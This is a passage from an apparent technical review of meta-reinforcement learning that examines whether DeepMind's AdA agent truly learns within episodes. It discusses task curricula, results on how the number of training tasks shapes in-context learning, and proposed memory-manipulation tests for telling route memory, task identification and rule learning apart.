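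A filter that scores only first attempts can reject games that would be excellent practice in learning from earlier trials. Suppose a game has a long chain of hidden rules, and the agent never completes it in one trial but usually does by the fourth. The agent and the control policy both score zero in all ten test episodes, so the filter rejects the game.

AdA's other curriculum, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 useful tasks. At each turn, it does one of two things:

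1. With probability 0.2, it picks a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. It favours tasks with high scores for usefulness and those it has not used recently, whose scores may be out of date.
2. Otherwise, it draws a new task from the pool and has the agent play it without training. If the new task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it replaces that task.

A task can stay in the archive as long as its score remains high. Ideally, the score would be the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible return on the task and the agent's own. The best possible return is usually unknown, so AdA's curriculum uses prediction errors instead. At each step, the network estimates its future reward, $\hat v_t$. One step later, it has a reward $r_t$ and a new estimate, and the size of the temporal-difference (TD) error is

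$$|r_t + \gamma \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t|$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the agent expects a total of 10, then breaks an object it needs and lowers its estimate to 2, the error is about 8. The curriculum averages these errors over the steps of the last trial only. It then adjusts for the fact that errors tend to be larger in episodes with fewer trials.

The three-pair game shows why the last trial matters. On the first trial, even a perfect player has only a one-in-three chance of success. Counting only that trial's reward, the player's estimate is 1/3, which is off by 2/3 when it succeeds and by 1/3 when it fails, for an average error of 4/9. By the third trial, a good learner knows the answer and its error is zero, while a fixed policy that chooses at random still has an average error of 4/9.

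First-trial scores would rate the game as equally useful for both agents. With last-trial scores, the curriculum moves the good learner on to other games and keeps the fixed policy practising this one. The team found that last-trial scores gave better performance and faster learning than scores from the first trial or from all trials. It did not report whether this gain came mostly in later trials.

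The team also tried two scores based on the network's own predictions about the next step. The first compares the future reward the network predicted for that step with its estimate on reaching it, and did worse than the TD error. The second compares predicted and actual action probabilities. It matched the TD error after 13 trials but did worse on the first attempt, so the team chose the TD error.

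Both curricula strongly outperformed sampling tasks uniformly. Prioritised level replay did better than no-op filtering, especially with many trials. The team attributes this to its regret-based score. Another possible reason is that prioritised level replay judges a task by the agent's last trial, while no-op filtering discards tasks that the agent can solve only after learning something. Giving the no-op filter last-trial results could separate these explanations.

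A curriculum can raise scores without making an agent a better learner. Both curricula also greatly improved first-attempt scores, so much of their benefit probably comes from general competence. The extra advantage of prioritised level replay at high trial counts is better evidence for an effect on adaptation, though the ablation included only one trained network per curriculum.

### Do regret estimates choose the right tasks?

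Prediction error can be low even when regret is high. An agent that never solves a solvable game and has learned to predict zero reward has zero TD error but the maximum possible regret. The AdA team notes that TD errors tend to grow as an agent earns more reward, which could favour tasks the agent already plays well.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar problem with two common estimates of regret. One averages positive prediction errors over an episode. The other subtracts the agent's current estimate of its return from the highest return it has earned on the task. They mainly tested these estimates on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 layouts, ranging from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved, and compared the estimates with its success rate $p$.

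They judged the estimates against a simple measure they call learnability:

$$p(1-p)$$

Learnability is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. The estimate based on the highest return did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success. The estimate based on positive prediction errors was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that it also gave high priority to layouts the robot had mastered. The researchers think this is probably because an agent that sees little of its surroundings predicts its future reward poorly.

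Rutherford and colleagues built a curriculum around learnability. It periodically tests the agent on thousands of random tasks and keeps those with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$. Half of the agent's training tasks come from this set, and the rest are random. On single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success, but the learnability curriculum did better on each agent's hardest layouts. A curriculum that used an almost exact measure of regret did equally well, which suggests that regret is a good way to choose tasks when it is estimated accurately.

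The learnability curriculum was also tested on a meta-reinforcement learning task in XLand-Minigrid, a much simpler grid world modelled on XLand. Over five training runs, it beat both prioritised level replay and random sampling. The results cover the agent's overall return and its performance on its worst tasks, but don't separate earlier attempts from later ones. They therefore support using learnability to train a better agent in this setting, but don't show whether it makes the agent adapt more.

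Rutherford and colleagues did not test AdA's score, which is the size of one-step prediction errors in the last trial, so their criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But AdA also sees only part of its world, so its predictions may have the same weakness. Scoring the last trial could reduce the problem, since by then the agent has had more chance to learn what to expect.

The two sets of results are also in tension. AdA's no-op filter resembles a learnability test, because it requires varied scores and rejects tasks the agent usually does well on. Yet the AdA team found that prioritised level replay did better than this filter, while Rutherford and colleagues found that learnability did better than prioritised level replay. The no-op filter accepts any task above its thresholds, whereas the learnability curriculum picks the most learnable from thousands. The two projects also used different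 environments and different versions of prioritised level replay.

In a game with hidden rules, learnability also depends on the trial. A perfect player of the three-pair game succeeds a third of the time on its first attempt, so the learnability is 2/9. By the third trial it always succeeds, so the learnability is zero. A curriculum that used first-attempt success would keep selecting the game even when the agent had nothing left to learn from it.

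### Does population-based training favour learners?

In the population-based training of the 2021 agents, a weaker agent received a better agent's weights, settings and current mix of training tasks. The settings that varied were the thresholds for choosing tasks, the learning rate and one other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the first two generations, an agent counted as better than another if it earned some reward on a larger share of the validation tasks. In later generations, it needed a higher normalised score at the 10th, 20th or 50th percentile and no lower score at the other two, so excelling at a few games while failing at many others was not enough.

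To measure the effect of population-based training, the team instead trained eight agents with fixed settings and took the best one. Its 10th-percentile score was about 20% lower than that of the best agent from the full method. Since both methods involve selection, the 20% gap measures the benefit of copying successful agents and changing their settings during training, compared with only choosing the best agent at the end.

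This result is not evidence that population-based training favours agents that learn during an episode. With one trial per task, the training could favour such agents only if learning within the trial raised their scores, which the experiment did not measure. The improvement could equally have come from better thresholds for choosing tasks.

One could test whether population selection favours learners by starting with a population that contains both learners and fixed policies. Lange and Sprekeler's networks near the boundary between exploring and not exploring would be suitable, since the same training produces both types. One version of population-based training would compare first-trial scores, and another last-trial scores. If selection favours learners, their share should grow faster in the second version.

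AdA adapts across trials without this kind of selection, and the memory comparison produced an adapting agent from one network trained alone.

The AdA team selected between training runs when it used the hand-written tasks to choose hyperparameters. One agent ranked above another only if its median score was at least as high at every number of trials and higher at one or more. This selection may have made AdA a stronger learner, but gradient descent had to produce adaptation in the individual runs before the team could choose between them.

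## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The AdA team compared only two pool sizes, both very large. Smaller networks train quickly enough for researchers to test many pool sizes and find the size at which the learned strategy changes. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used up to 1,000 training runs for a single chart.

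Most of the detailed evidence comes from supervised learning. The network receives a series of examples with their correct answers, then predicts the answer to a new example. A task is the rule that links examples to answers, such as a particular way of labelling images. The network has no influence over which examples it sees, so these experiments don't test exploration, but they can show whether it learns from the evidence it receives.

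### Memorising, identifying and learning tasks

Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images with one random transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. A Transformer predicted the labels of 100 images in sequence, receiving the correct label after each prediction.

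To measure learning within a sequence, they subtracted the network's accuracy on the first image from its accuracy on the last. They did this for training tasks, for new scramblings of the digits, and for tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks went through three phases:

| Number of training tasks | On training tasks | On new tasks |
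|---|---|---|
| Small | Accurate from the first image, with no further gain | No gain |
| Intermediate | Accuracy rises during the sequence | No gain |
| Large | Accuracy rises during the sequence | Accuracy rises, even with clothing pictures |

When trained on few tasks, the network behaves like a fixed policy. Each transformation changes the look of the images in its own way, so the network can recall the right labelling from one image. With more tasks, it performs task identification, which means it needs several examples to determine which of its training tasks it has been given. It can work out a new labelling only in the last phase.

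The last phase required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. Kirsch and colleagues also trained 32 networks from different starting weights at each of several task counts around the transition. At about 6,000 tasks, some networks memorised and others learned, with almost none in between. With more tasks, they always became learners. A single training run near such a boundary could therefore be misleading, and the AdA team trained only one network for each combination of pool size and model size.

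The learning procedure worked on unfamiliar kinds of image, but not equally well. The network was trained on about 34 million digit tasks. After seeing 99 examples of a new task, it labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits, 62% for clothing and 19% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Random guessing would score 10%. A conventional classifier trained by gradient descent on the same examples scored 70%, 51% and 15%.

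More tasks also made training harder. With 65,536 tasks, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. With too many tasks, the loss still hadn't dropped when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the delay by using the same labelling for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. A larger pool of tasks therefore helps only if the network gets past this plateau, either because training lasts long enough or because the choice of tasks makes learning easy enough.

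The size of the network's memory was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of weights. A recurrent network reached only 25% on the digit tasks. This fits the AdA team's finding that a plain recurrent network did not adapt in XLand 2.0.

### A threshold in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem where the best possible answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example consists of an input $x$, also eight numbers, and a target $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts the target for each new input.

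They drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution and trained only on those. The predictor with the lowest possible error on this pool estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the training vectors:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors that vector $i$ makes on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. These weights are the Bayesian beliefs about the task, for a pool of $M$ equally likely tasks. The best predictor for new tasks from the same normal distribution is ridge regression, which allows $w$ to be any vector:

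$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and targets so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose each task is a single slope, training contains only the slopes −1 and 1, and a new task has slope 2. The network sees the input 1 with the target 2 four times. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, the first predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, and more examples cannot raise it above 1. Ridge regression estimates 8/4.25, or about 1.88, and gets closer to 2 with more examples.

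The first predictor learns from the examples, although researchers usually call it "memorising". It starts with an average of the stored tasks and identifies the current task by narrowing them down, a process called task identification. Its error on training tasks falls as it sees more examples, just as an agent that recognises familiar XLand games would improve from trial to trial.

Raventós and colleagues trained Transformers on up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it moved gradually toward ridge regression. They then kept the number of tasks the same and increased the number of training examples for each. Extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression when the number of tasks was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but below that threshold it could push the network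 away from ridge regression and make it worse on new tasks.

This directly answers part of the finite-pool problem. Above the threshold, the networks used a method that also works for tasks outside the training list, though it had a slightly higher error on the training tasks.

The threshold depended on the network and the problem. For a smaller Transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the task vectors from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The number of vectors needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with length, much faster than the threshold did, so the networks were not simply matching each new task to a similar one from training.

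Still, every task in this experiment is a linear rule drawn from the same distribution. A network above the threshold has learned how to find any such rule, but the experiment doesn't require it to learn a different kind, such as a curve. The clothing test of Kirsch and colleagues goes further because its images come from outside the training distribution.

### In-context learning can fade

A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the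 labels in its weights and ignore the examples.

Singh and colleagues tested the two strategies separately. In one test, they gave familiar characters random new labels, so the model could succeed only by copying from the context. In the other, the context contained no matching character, so the model had to rely on stored labels.

With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, even though the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on the stored-label test rose slowly. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so copying had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

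More characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline. To test whether this was only because there were more images, the researchers compared 12,800 characters with 20 images each against 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Both sets contain 256,000 images, but copying persisted better with the set that had more characters. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for the length of training they tested, though too strong a penalty brought it back.

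The network in this experiment drifts toward a fixed policy, since a stored label never changes with experience. In the regression experiments, a network below the threshold drifts toward task identification. An XLand agent could in principle do either. With a fixed policy, it would no longer do better in later trials than in its first. With task identification, it would still improve on training games, and only tests on new games would reveal the loss of adaptation.

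### Why one strategy replaces the other

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor makes slightly smaller errors on the training tasks than the generalising one, but a network has to store every task to use it, while the generalising predictor needs the same simple procedure for any number of tasks. If training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later, a network will generalise before it memorises.

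They express the balance as the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks:

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in accuracy on the training tasks, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the result. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of trained networks. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the point in training when memorising takes over:

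$$(N^*)^{1-\alpha} = \frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1/2 and that doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra complexity and halves the advantage in accuracy. The right-hand side then quadruples, and because the left-hand side is the square root of $N^*$, the change comes sixteen times later. A moderate increase in the number of tasks can therefore postpone memorising beyond the end of any realistic training run.

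The formula described Transformers well when they were trained on linear regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting which balls will be drawn from an urn. For linear regression, it explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where two strategies account for nearly everything a network does. An XLand agent might also act from a fixed habit, follow a remembered route or combine several strategies.

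Researchers disagree about whether the regression threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for 2 million steps and found no drift toward memorising when the number of training tasks was above the threshold. In the urn game, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drifted slowly toward memorising even with many tasks. The two results may be compatible, since such a slow drift could easily go unnoticed in a different setting.

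Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the cause inside the network. They trained small Transformers to predict sequences of ten symbols. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A network can generalise by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what followed them, or memorise by working out which chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights.

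Gibson and colleagues found that the two strategies use different circuits, and that two thresholds in $K$ separate them. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms first. Between the thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then switches to memorising. The generalising period becomes about four times as long each time the distance between $K$ and the upper threshold halves. Above the upper threshold, they suggest, the network generalises indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains. If so, limited capacity can make generalising permanent, at least in a network of a given size.

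Other researchers doubt that competing circuits are essential. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the regression problem with kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and cannot develop new circuits. As the amount of training data grows, these models first learn the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the individual tasks. In one example, the model passes through the ridge-like stage, where it generalises, with only 16 training tasks.

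For example, the slopes −1 and 1 have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as a standard normal distribution. A model that has picked up only the average and variance treats a slope of 2 as possible and can learn it. To memorise the training set, the model must also pick up that every slope is either −1 or 1. On this account, the model reaches the generalising solution partway through learning the memorising one.

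Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on Transformers by removing such finer regularities from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks. This substantially delayed memorisation. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution, rather than on how many there are. That conclusion is specific to regression, but it suggests that two pools of tasks of equal size could train very different agents.

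Simplified models that researchers can solve mathematically show similar patterns. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on test tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks but falls steadily when there are 100. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models documents drawn from a set of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the model first learns from context and later specialises in the training topics, and it specialises later when there are more topics.

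### Reinforcement learning with many tasks

Comparable experiments with agents take much more computation, because an agent has to play each task to learn from it. *XLand-100B* (2024) notes that most earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning used either very simple sets of tasks or small sets of hard ones. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) made larger experiments practical with *XLand-MiniGrid*, the grid world that Rutherford and colleagues later used. Its goals and production rules are like those of XLand, it runs at millions of steps per second, and it comes with ready-made sets of millions of unique tasks. *Kinetix* (2024) offers another open-ended set of tasks, based on physical control.

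*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the closest counterpart to the supervised experiments. Its test problem, ColorGrid, is a grid of cells that the designers can rearrange, with a reward for each cell. An $n$ by $n$ grid has $(n^2)!$ arrangements, so a 3 by 3 grid has 362,880. The agent can hardly predict the result of a move until it has worked out the current arrangement.

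The researchers varied the number of training arrangements and the number of reward functions separately, using a version of the method that Duan and colleagues introduced. Increasing either number improved performance on new tasks, but the gap between performance on training tasks and new tasks closed only when the agent trained on a varied mixture of both. An agent trained on many tasks can therefore still generalise poorly if the tasks all vary in the same way. The comparison of AdA's two pools could not show this because the numbers of worlds and games increased together.

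*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods that infer the task from recent experience. Its tests include Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. One version of Meta-World trains on 10 kinds of task and another on 45. More varied training environments improved test performance, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method.

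Two other projects study learning at test time. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 tasks that improves by trial and error on some tasks but cannot yet handle significantly new ones. On one new task, opening a door inward with simulated hands, it stayed at 31% of the demonstrator's performance. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a language-model agent that trains over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack. The researchers then test it on different games, including Mastermind. This is harder than handling new layouts of a familiar game, since a strategy for Minesweeper is of little use in Mastermind.

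The ColorGrid and Meta-World results show that variety in training helps agents on new tasks, and the *Vintix* result shows that an agent can improve during a test. None of these results shows how the gain from the first trial to the last changes as the number of training tasks grows. Plotting that relationship would give a reinforcement learning equivalent of the three phases that Kirsch and colleagues found.

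### More levels can improve a fixed policy

Without that curve, better scores on new tasks are ambiguous. One example is Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The goal is for an agent to learn one policy that handles all the variation in a game, instead of memorising a few levels.

Suppose an agent trains on ten levels of a game that involves jumping over gaps. It can recognise each level by its scenery and remember when to jump. With 10,000 levels, memorising them is harder, and the agent does better to jump whenever it reaches a gap. Its success rate on new levels might rise from 20% to 80%. But if it misjudges an unusual gap on its first attempt, it will still misjudge it on its fifth, because the extra training levels have produced a much better fixed policy but no learning within the episode.

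LEEP, the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues whose theory assumes policies without memory, achieved this kind of improvement in Procgen.

A robust fixed policy often has to compromise. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents trained across varied environments often perform below their potential in individual ones. For example, an agent that drives the same way on ice and dry road will be too cautious on the dry road, while one that notices how the car responds can adjust. Researchers can see the gain from adjusting only if they compare early and late performance in the same environment, as Kirsch and colleagues did with the first and last images.

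### What carries over to XLand

The supervised experiments weaken the objection to AdA that training on a finite pool of tasks rewards only identifying which pool task the agent faces. The regression networks learned a method that also works on tasks outside their training pool, and AdA could have done the same.

One of the AdA ablations also fits, since the larger network gained more from the larger pool of tasks. That would be expected if greater capacity makes memorising easier, as it did when Wurgaft and colleagues widened part of their networks. However, Singh and colleagues found that widening a different part made in-context learning last longer, so a larger network does not always memorise more. Ordinary overfitting by a fixed policy would also produce the pattern seen in AdA.

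The thresholds do not carry over from one setting to another. In the regression experiments alone, they ranged from a few thousand tasks to tens of thousands, depending on the network and the length of the task vectors. *XLand-100B* provides recorded play from nearly 30,000 grid-world tasks, which would be enough for learning to emerge in the digit experiment, yet the in-context learning methods it tested still struggled on new tasks. Those methods learned from recordings rather than from their own play, so the comparison with AdA is loose, but it shows that the number of tasks alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent adapts to new ones.

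It is harder to decide what counts as a new task in XLand than in linear regression, where each new vector is a new rule. A new XLand world can leave the rules unchanged, and many games differ only in which objects they use. For example, 12 kinds of object allow 660 games in which a single rule turns two different objects into a third, since there are 66 possible pairs and each could make any of the 10 other objects. An agent can solve all of them by trying pairs until the right object appears.

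Nobody has established how many task families the games in AdA's larger pool fall into. If there are few, AdA could adapt to every test task by identifying its family and filling in the details, but if there are many, it would need a more general procedure. Turnbull and Simon's work suggests that how tasks are spread across the range of possibilities may matter as much as how many there are.

Repetition also matters, because a model that sees each task fewer times has less opportunity to memorise it. Raventós and colleagues' larger Transformer saw about 7,800 sequences for each task in a pool of 16,384. By the earlier rough estimate, the agents in AdA's pool comparison played each game for about 750 episodes on average with the smaller pool and 75 with the larger one. But an XLand episode contains far more information than 16 regression examples, so these figures cannot show whether AdA was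 above or below a threshold.

A more basic difference is that XLand agents gather their own data. In a supervised version of the three-pair game, the network would receive a record showing that pair A failed and pair B worked, and would only have to learn to use it. An XLand agent has to try the pairs first. If it always presses a button that gives a safe reward, it never finds out which pair works, so training can't improve how it uses that information.

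Adding training tasks does not solve this problem by itself. Lange and Sprekeler's networks sometimes kept to a safe behavior even when exploring would have earned more reward. An agent that does this could train on more and more tasks and improve its fixed policy without learning to adapt in context. The delay that Kirsch and colleagues observed with large numbers of tasks might also be longer for agents, because rewards are a noisier training signal than correct labels.

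An agent's ability to adapt in context may also fade with longer training, and a single set of final scores cannot rule this out. AdA clearly improved over trials on new tasks when the team tested it. The team could check for fading by testing saved copies from different stages of training. If the improvement over trials shrank on new games but held steady on training games, that would indicate that the agent was shifting from learning tasks to identifying ones it already knew.

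XLand-MiniGrid would be a practical environment for the missing experiment. Researchers could keep the worlds the same and train several networks on each of, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 games. They could then compare each agent's first and last trials on training games in new layouts, new games from the same generator, and games with a rule structure absent from training. An agent that identifies whole games would improve only on the training games. One that has learned the families would also improve on new games from the generator, and only a more general learner should improve on all three kinds. As with AdA, researchers would also need to move the objects between trials to isolate what the agent had learned about the rules.

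## Tests that change the agent's experience or memory

AdA's rising scores show that its memory of earlier trials matters, but the agent could be remembering a route, recognising a familiar type of game or learning a new rule. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by changing the agent's experience or memory and seeing what it does next. DeepMind ran one such experiment on the 2021 agents and another on AdA.

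### Changing the goal partway through an episode

The Open-Ended Learning Team's 2021 agent kept the same goal throughout each training episode. To test how it would handle a change of goal, the team chose 500 tasks with simple, single-predicate goals and lengthened the episodes by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, which did not count toward its score, and then received a different goal for the remaining 900. The co-players did nothing.

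The team compared this agent with one whose memory was reset when the goal changed. The reset agent had no record of the first goal, so it was in much the same position as an agent starting a normal episode. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reports that the two agents scored almost exactly the same.

The agent therefore follows whichever goal it currently sees, even in a situation that never arose in training. Its design probably helps, because the LSTM does not take the goal as input, so its summary of past observations still applies when the goal changes.

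But the result is not evidence of learning, because both the agent and the reset agent could read the new goal as soon as the team changed it. A fixed policy that acts on the displayed goal would pass this test.

The agent with an intact memory had already spent a minute in the same world, so it could have used what it saw there to reach its new target sooner and outscore the reset agent. Its scores were not clearly higher, but the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Suppose an agent normally takes 60 steps to satisfy its goal and keeps it satisfied for the other 840, for a score of 840. If remembering the layout halves the search, its score rises to 870, an increase of less than 4%. Tasks that require a long search would be a more sensitive test.

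### Showing AdA a solution

The AdA team tested whether AdA could learn from a demonstration. In the first trial of each probe task, a fine-tuned agent controlled the player while AdA received observations as usual. AdA then played the remaining trials with the demonstration in its memory.

AdA had never trained on demonstrations. On the median task, it still scored higher after a demonstration than without one, at every number of trials, but it did not match the demonstrator.

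This result is the most direct evidence that AdA uses the contents of its memory. AdA had the same weights, layout and number of completed trials with and without the demonstration, and only the events of the first trial differed. An agent that improved only because time had passed or the trial counter had changed would not have benefited from watching a better player.

The demonstration also helps distinguish AdA's ability to use information from its ability to find it. In the three-pair game, a learner that explores for itself has a 2/3 chance of success in its second trial, while one that has seen the right pair is certain to succeed. By the third trial, both are certain to succeed. AdA's advantage from the demonstration did not disappear over later trials, which suggests that on some tasks its own exploration fails to find information it could use.

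A demonstration helped AdA with short routes, such as the one in "Navigation: hold up high", but not with the long route in "Navigation: find the cube". The team suspects that the full demonstration was too long for AdA's memory. Each layer can directly read only the last 300 steps, so it can no longer directly read the beginning of a 300-step demonstration once AdA starts its own trial.

Demonstrations of hidden rules helped AdA most when the solution needed only one or two rules. In "Same signature: match colours", AdA normally tries different objects until something works, but after a demonstration it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. On tasks that needed three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring, so it usually did no better than without a demonstration. In "Same signature: destroy to protect", for example, it did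 not seem to remember that the demonstrator had destroyed an object first.

These results do not establish that AdA learned the rules themselves. The objects return to their starting places after the demonstration, so AdA could go back to the two objects it had seen together without learning that their matching colours mattered. Its behaviour in the "Small workstation" tasks also suggests that it may not have learned the rules. AdA knocked distractor objects into arrangements that the demonstration had not included, which left the demonstration of little use. An agent that had learned the rules should cope better with a displaced object. However, the solution needs five rules and very careful handling, so AdA might have failed even if it understood some of them.

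AdA does more than replay the demonstrator's movements, at least on short routes. The team also tried human demonstrations on six tasks. On two of them, "Navigation: hold up high" and "Object permanence: yellow cube", AdA came close to the best possible performance and outscored the person it had watched. But human demonstrations did not help with "Spacer tool" and "Transform to transport", which require moving objects indirectly. The team thinks these two tasks may be too different from AdA's training tasks. If so, a demonstration can only help AdA choose among skills it already has.

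### Five controls

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports no tests, in its main text or appendices, that clear AdA's memory between trials, give it a memory from another task, move the objects while keeping the rules, or hide its reward. The "Same signature" tasks partly cover a fifth control, which keeps the layout but changes the rules, but the rules change only between episodes, and AdA starts each episode with an empty memory.

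The table gives the predictions for an agent that has already solved a game with hidden rules and is about to start another trial.

| Change | Fixed policy | Route memory | Task identification | Rule learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory | No effect | Returns to its first-trial score | Returns to its first-trial score | Returns to its first-trial score |
| Insert a memory of a game that looks the same but has a different rule | No effect | Follows the route from the other game | Uses the stored solution to the other game | Applies the rule of the other game |
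| Keep the rule, move the objects | No effect on average | Goes to the old positions | Finds the objects, then uses the same solution | Finds the objects, then applies the same rule |
| Keep the layout, change the rule | No effect on average | Repeats the old route | Fails, then looks for another stored solution | Fails, then works out the new rule |
| Hide the reward | No effect | Keeps improving if it can see when it succeeds | Keeps improving if it can see when it succeeds | Keeps improving if it can see when it succeeds |

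Moving the objects is the best way to tell whether an agent remembers a route or knows the rules. Separating task identification from rule learning is harder, because an agent can behave the same way whether it recalls a familiar rule or works it out. Distinguishing them requires testing the agent on a rule from a family that was absent from training.

Clearing AdA's whole memory just before the last trial of an episode would put the agent in almost the same position as in a one-trial episode, so it should get about the same score. The AdA team already measured scores in one-trial episodes, so this test would add little.

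Erasing selected events would be more informative. Suppose an agent playing the three-pair game tries A and fails, then tries B and succeeds. If researchers erase only the success, an agent that learns from failures can still rule out A, so it has a 1/2 chance of picking B next. An agent that can only repeat past successes must guess among all three pairs, so its chance is 1/3. With AdA, researchers would have to edit the history and run it through the network again to build a new memory, because deleting only the second trial's stored activations could leave the same information in later ones.

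AdA receives its last reward through three separate inputs, so researchers would have to mask all three to hide it. They could not set the inputs to zero, because AdA has learned that zero means its goal is not satisfied. A fairer test would use an agent trained with the reward hidden in some episodes and a signal marking those episodes.

The effect of removing the reward signal should depend on the game. If the goal is to hold a cube, the agent can see the cube in its hand. But in the probe task "Antimatter", the agent earns reward only while no black sphere has a clear line of sight to a yellow one anywhere in the world. The agent cannot check this in a single view, so losing the reward signal should hurt its performance more.

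### The three-pair game with an altered memory

In the three-pair game, we can predict the effects of some of these controls exactly. If researchers clear a learner's memory after each trial, its chance of a reward returns to 1/3 every time, and its expected total over six trials falls from five rewards to two.

Now suppose that B is the winning pair, but researchers give the agent a memory from an episode in which A won. An agent that learns from its memory will try A, so its chance of success is 0, which is lower than with no memory.

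| Memory at the start of the trial | Learner's chance of success | Random policy's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory of finding the winning pair | 1 | 1/3 |
| Empty | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A successful run of the same game | 1 | 1/3 |
| A successful run of a game with a different winning pair | 0 | 1/3 |
| A successful run of a game chosen at random | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A score below chance rules out the possibility that an unfamiliar memory merely disrupted the network and made the agent act at random, because a random agent would still succeed a third of the time. Random choices would produce ten failures in ten separate episodes less than 2% of the time. A second check is to give the agent a memory from another successful run of the same game, which should not lower its score.

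An experiment could easily miss the effect, as the last row of the table shows. If researchers choose the other game at random, it has the same winning pair a third of the time. The learner succeeds in those cases and fails in the rest, so it averages 1/3, the same as if it had ignored the memory. Researchers therefore need to report results for matching and mismatched memories separately.

AdA's four "Same signature" probe tasks look identical at the start, so researchers could save AdA's memory after it solves "match colours" and load it before a trial of "three steps". If AdA begins by bringing two objects of the same colour together, it is acting on the memory from "match colours".

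This would still not show whether AdA remembers the colours or the positions. "3 spheres jumbled", in which the player can reach only one of three spheres before time runs out, would be a good task for testing this. Researchers could wait until AdA has found the right sphere, then swap that sphere's position with another's. AdA should go to the new position and succeed if it remembers the colour, but pick up the wrong sphere and fail if it remembers the position.

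### An agent may be right to fail

The main objection to these tests is that they change the hidden rules, which never changed during AdA's training episodes. Once a pair had worked in training, the best policy was to keep using it. An agent that keeps using the old pair after a change may have learned the game and also learned, correctly for its training, that rules are permanent, so its failure would not show that it cannot adapt.

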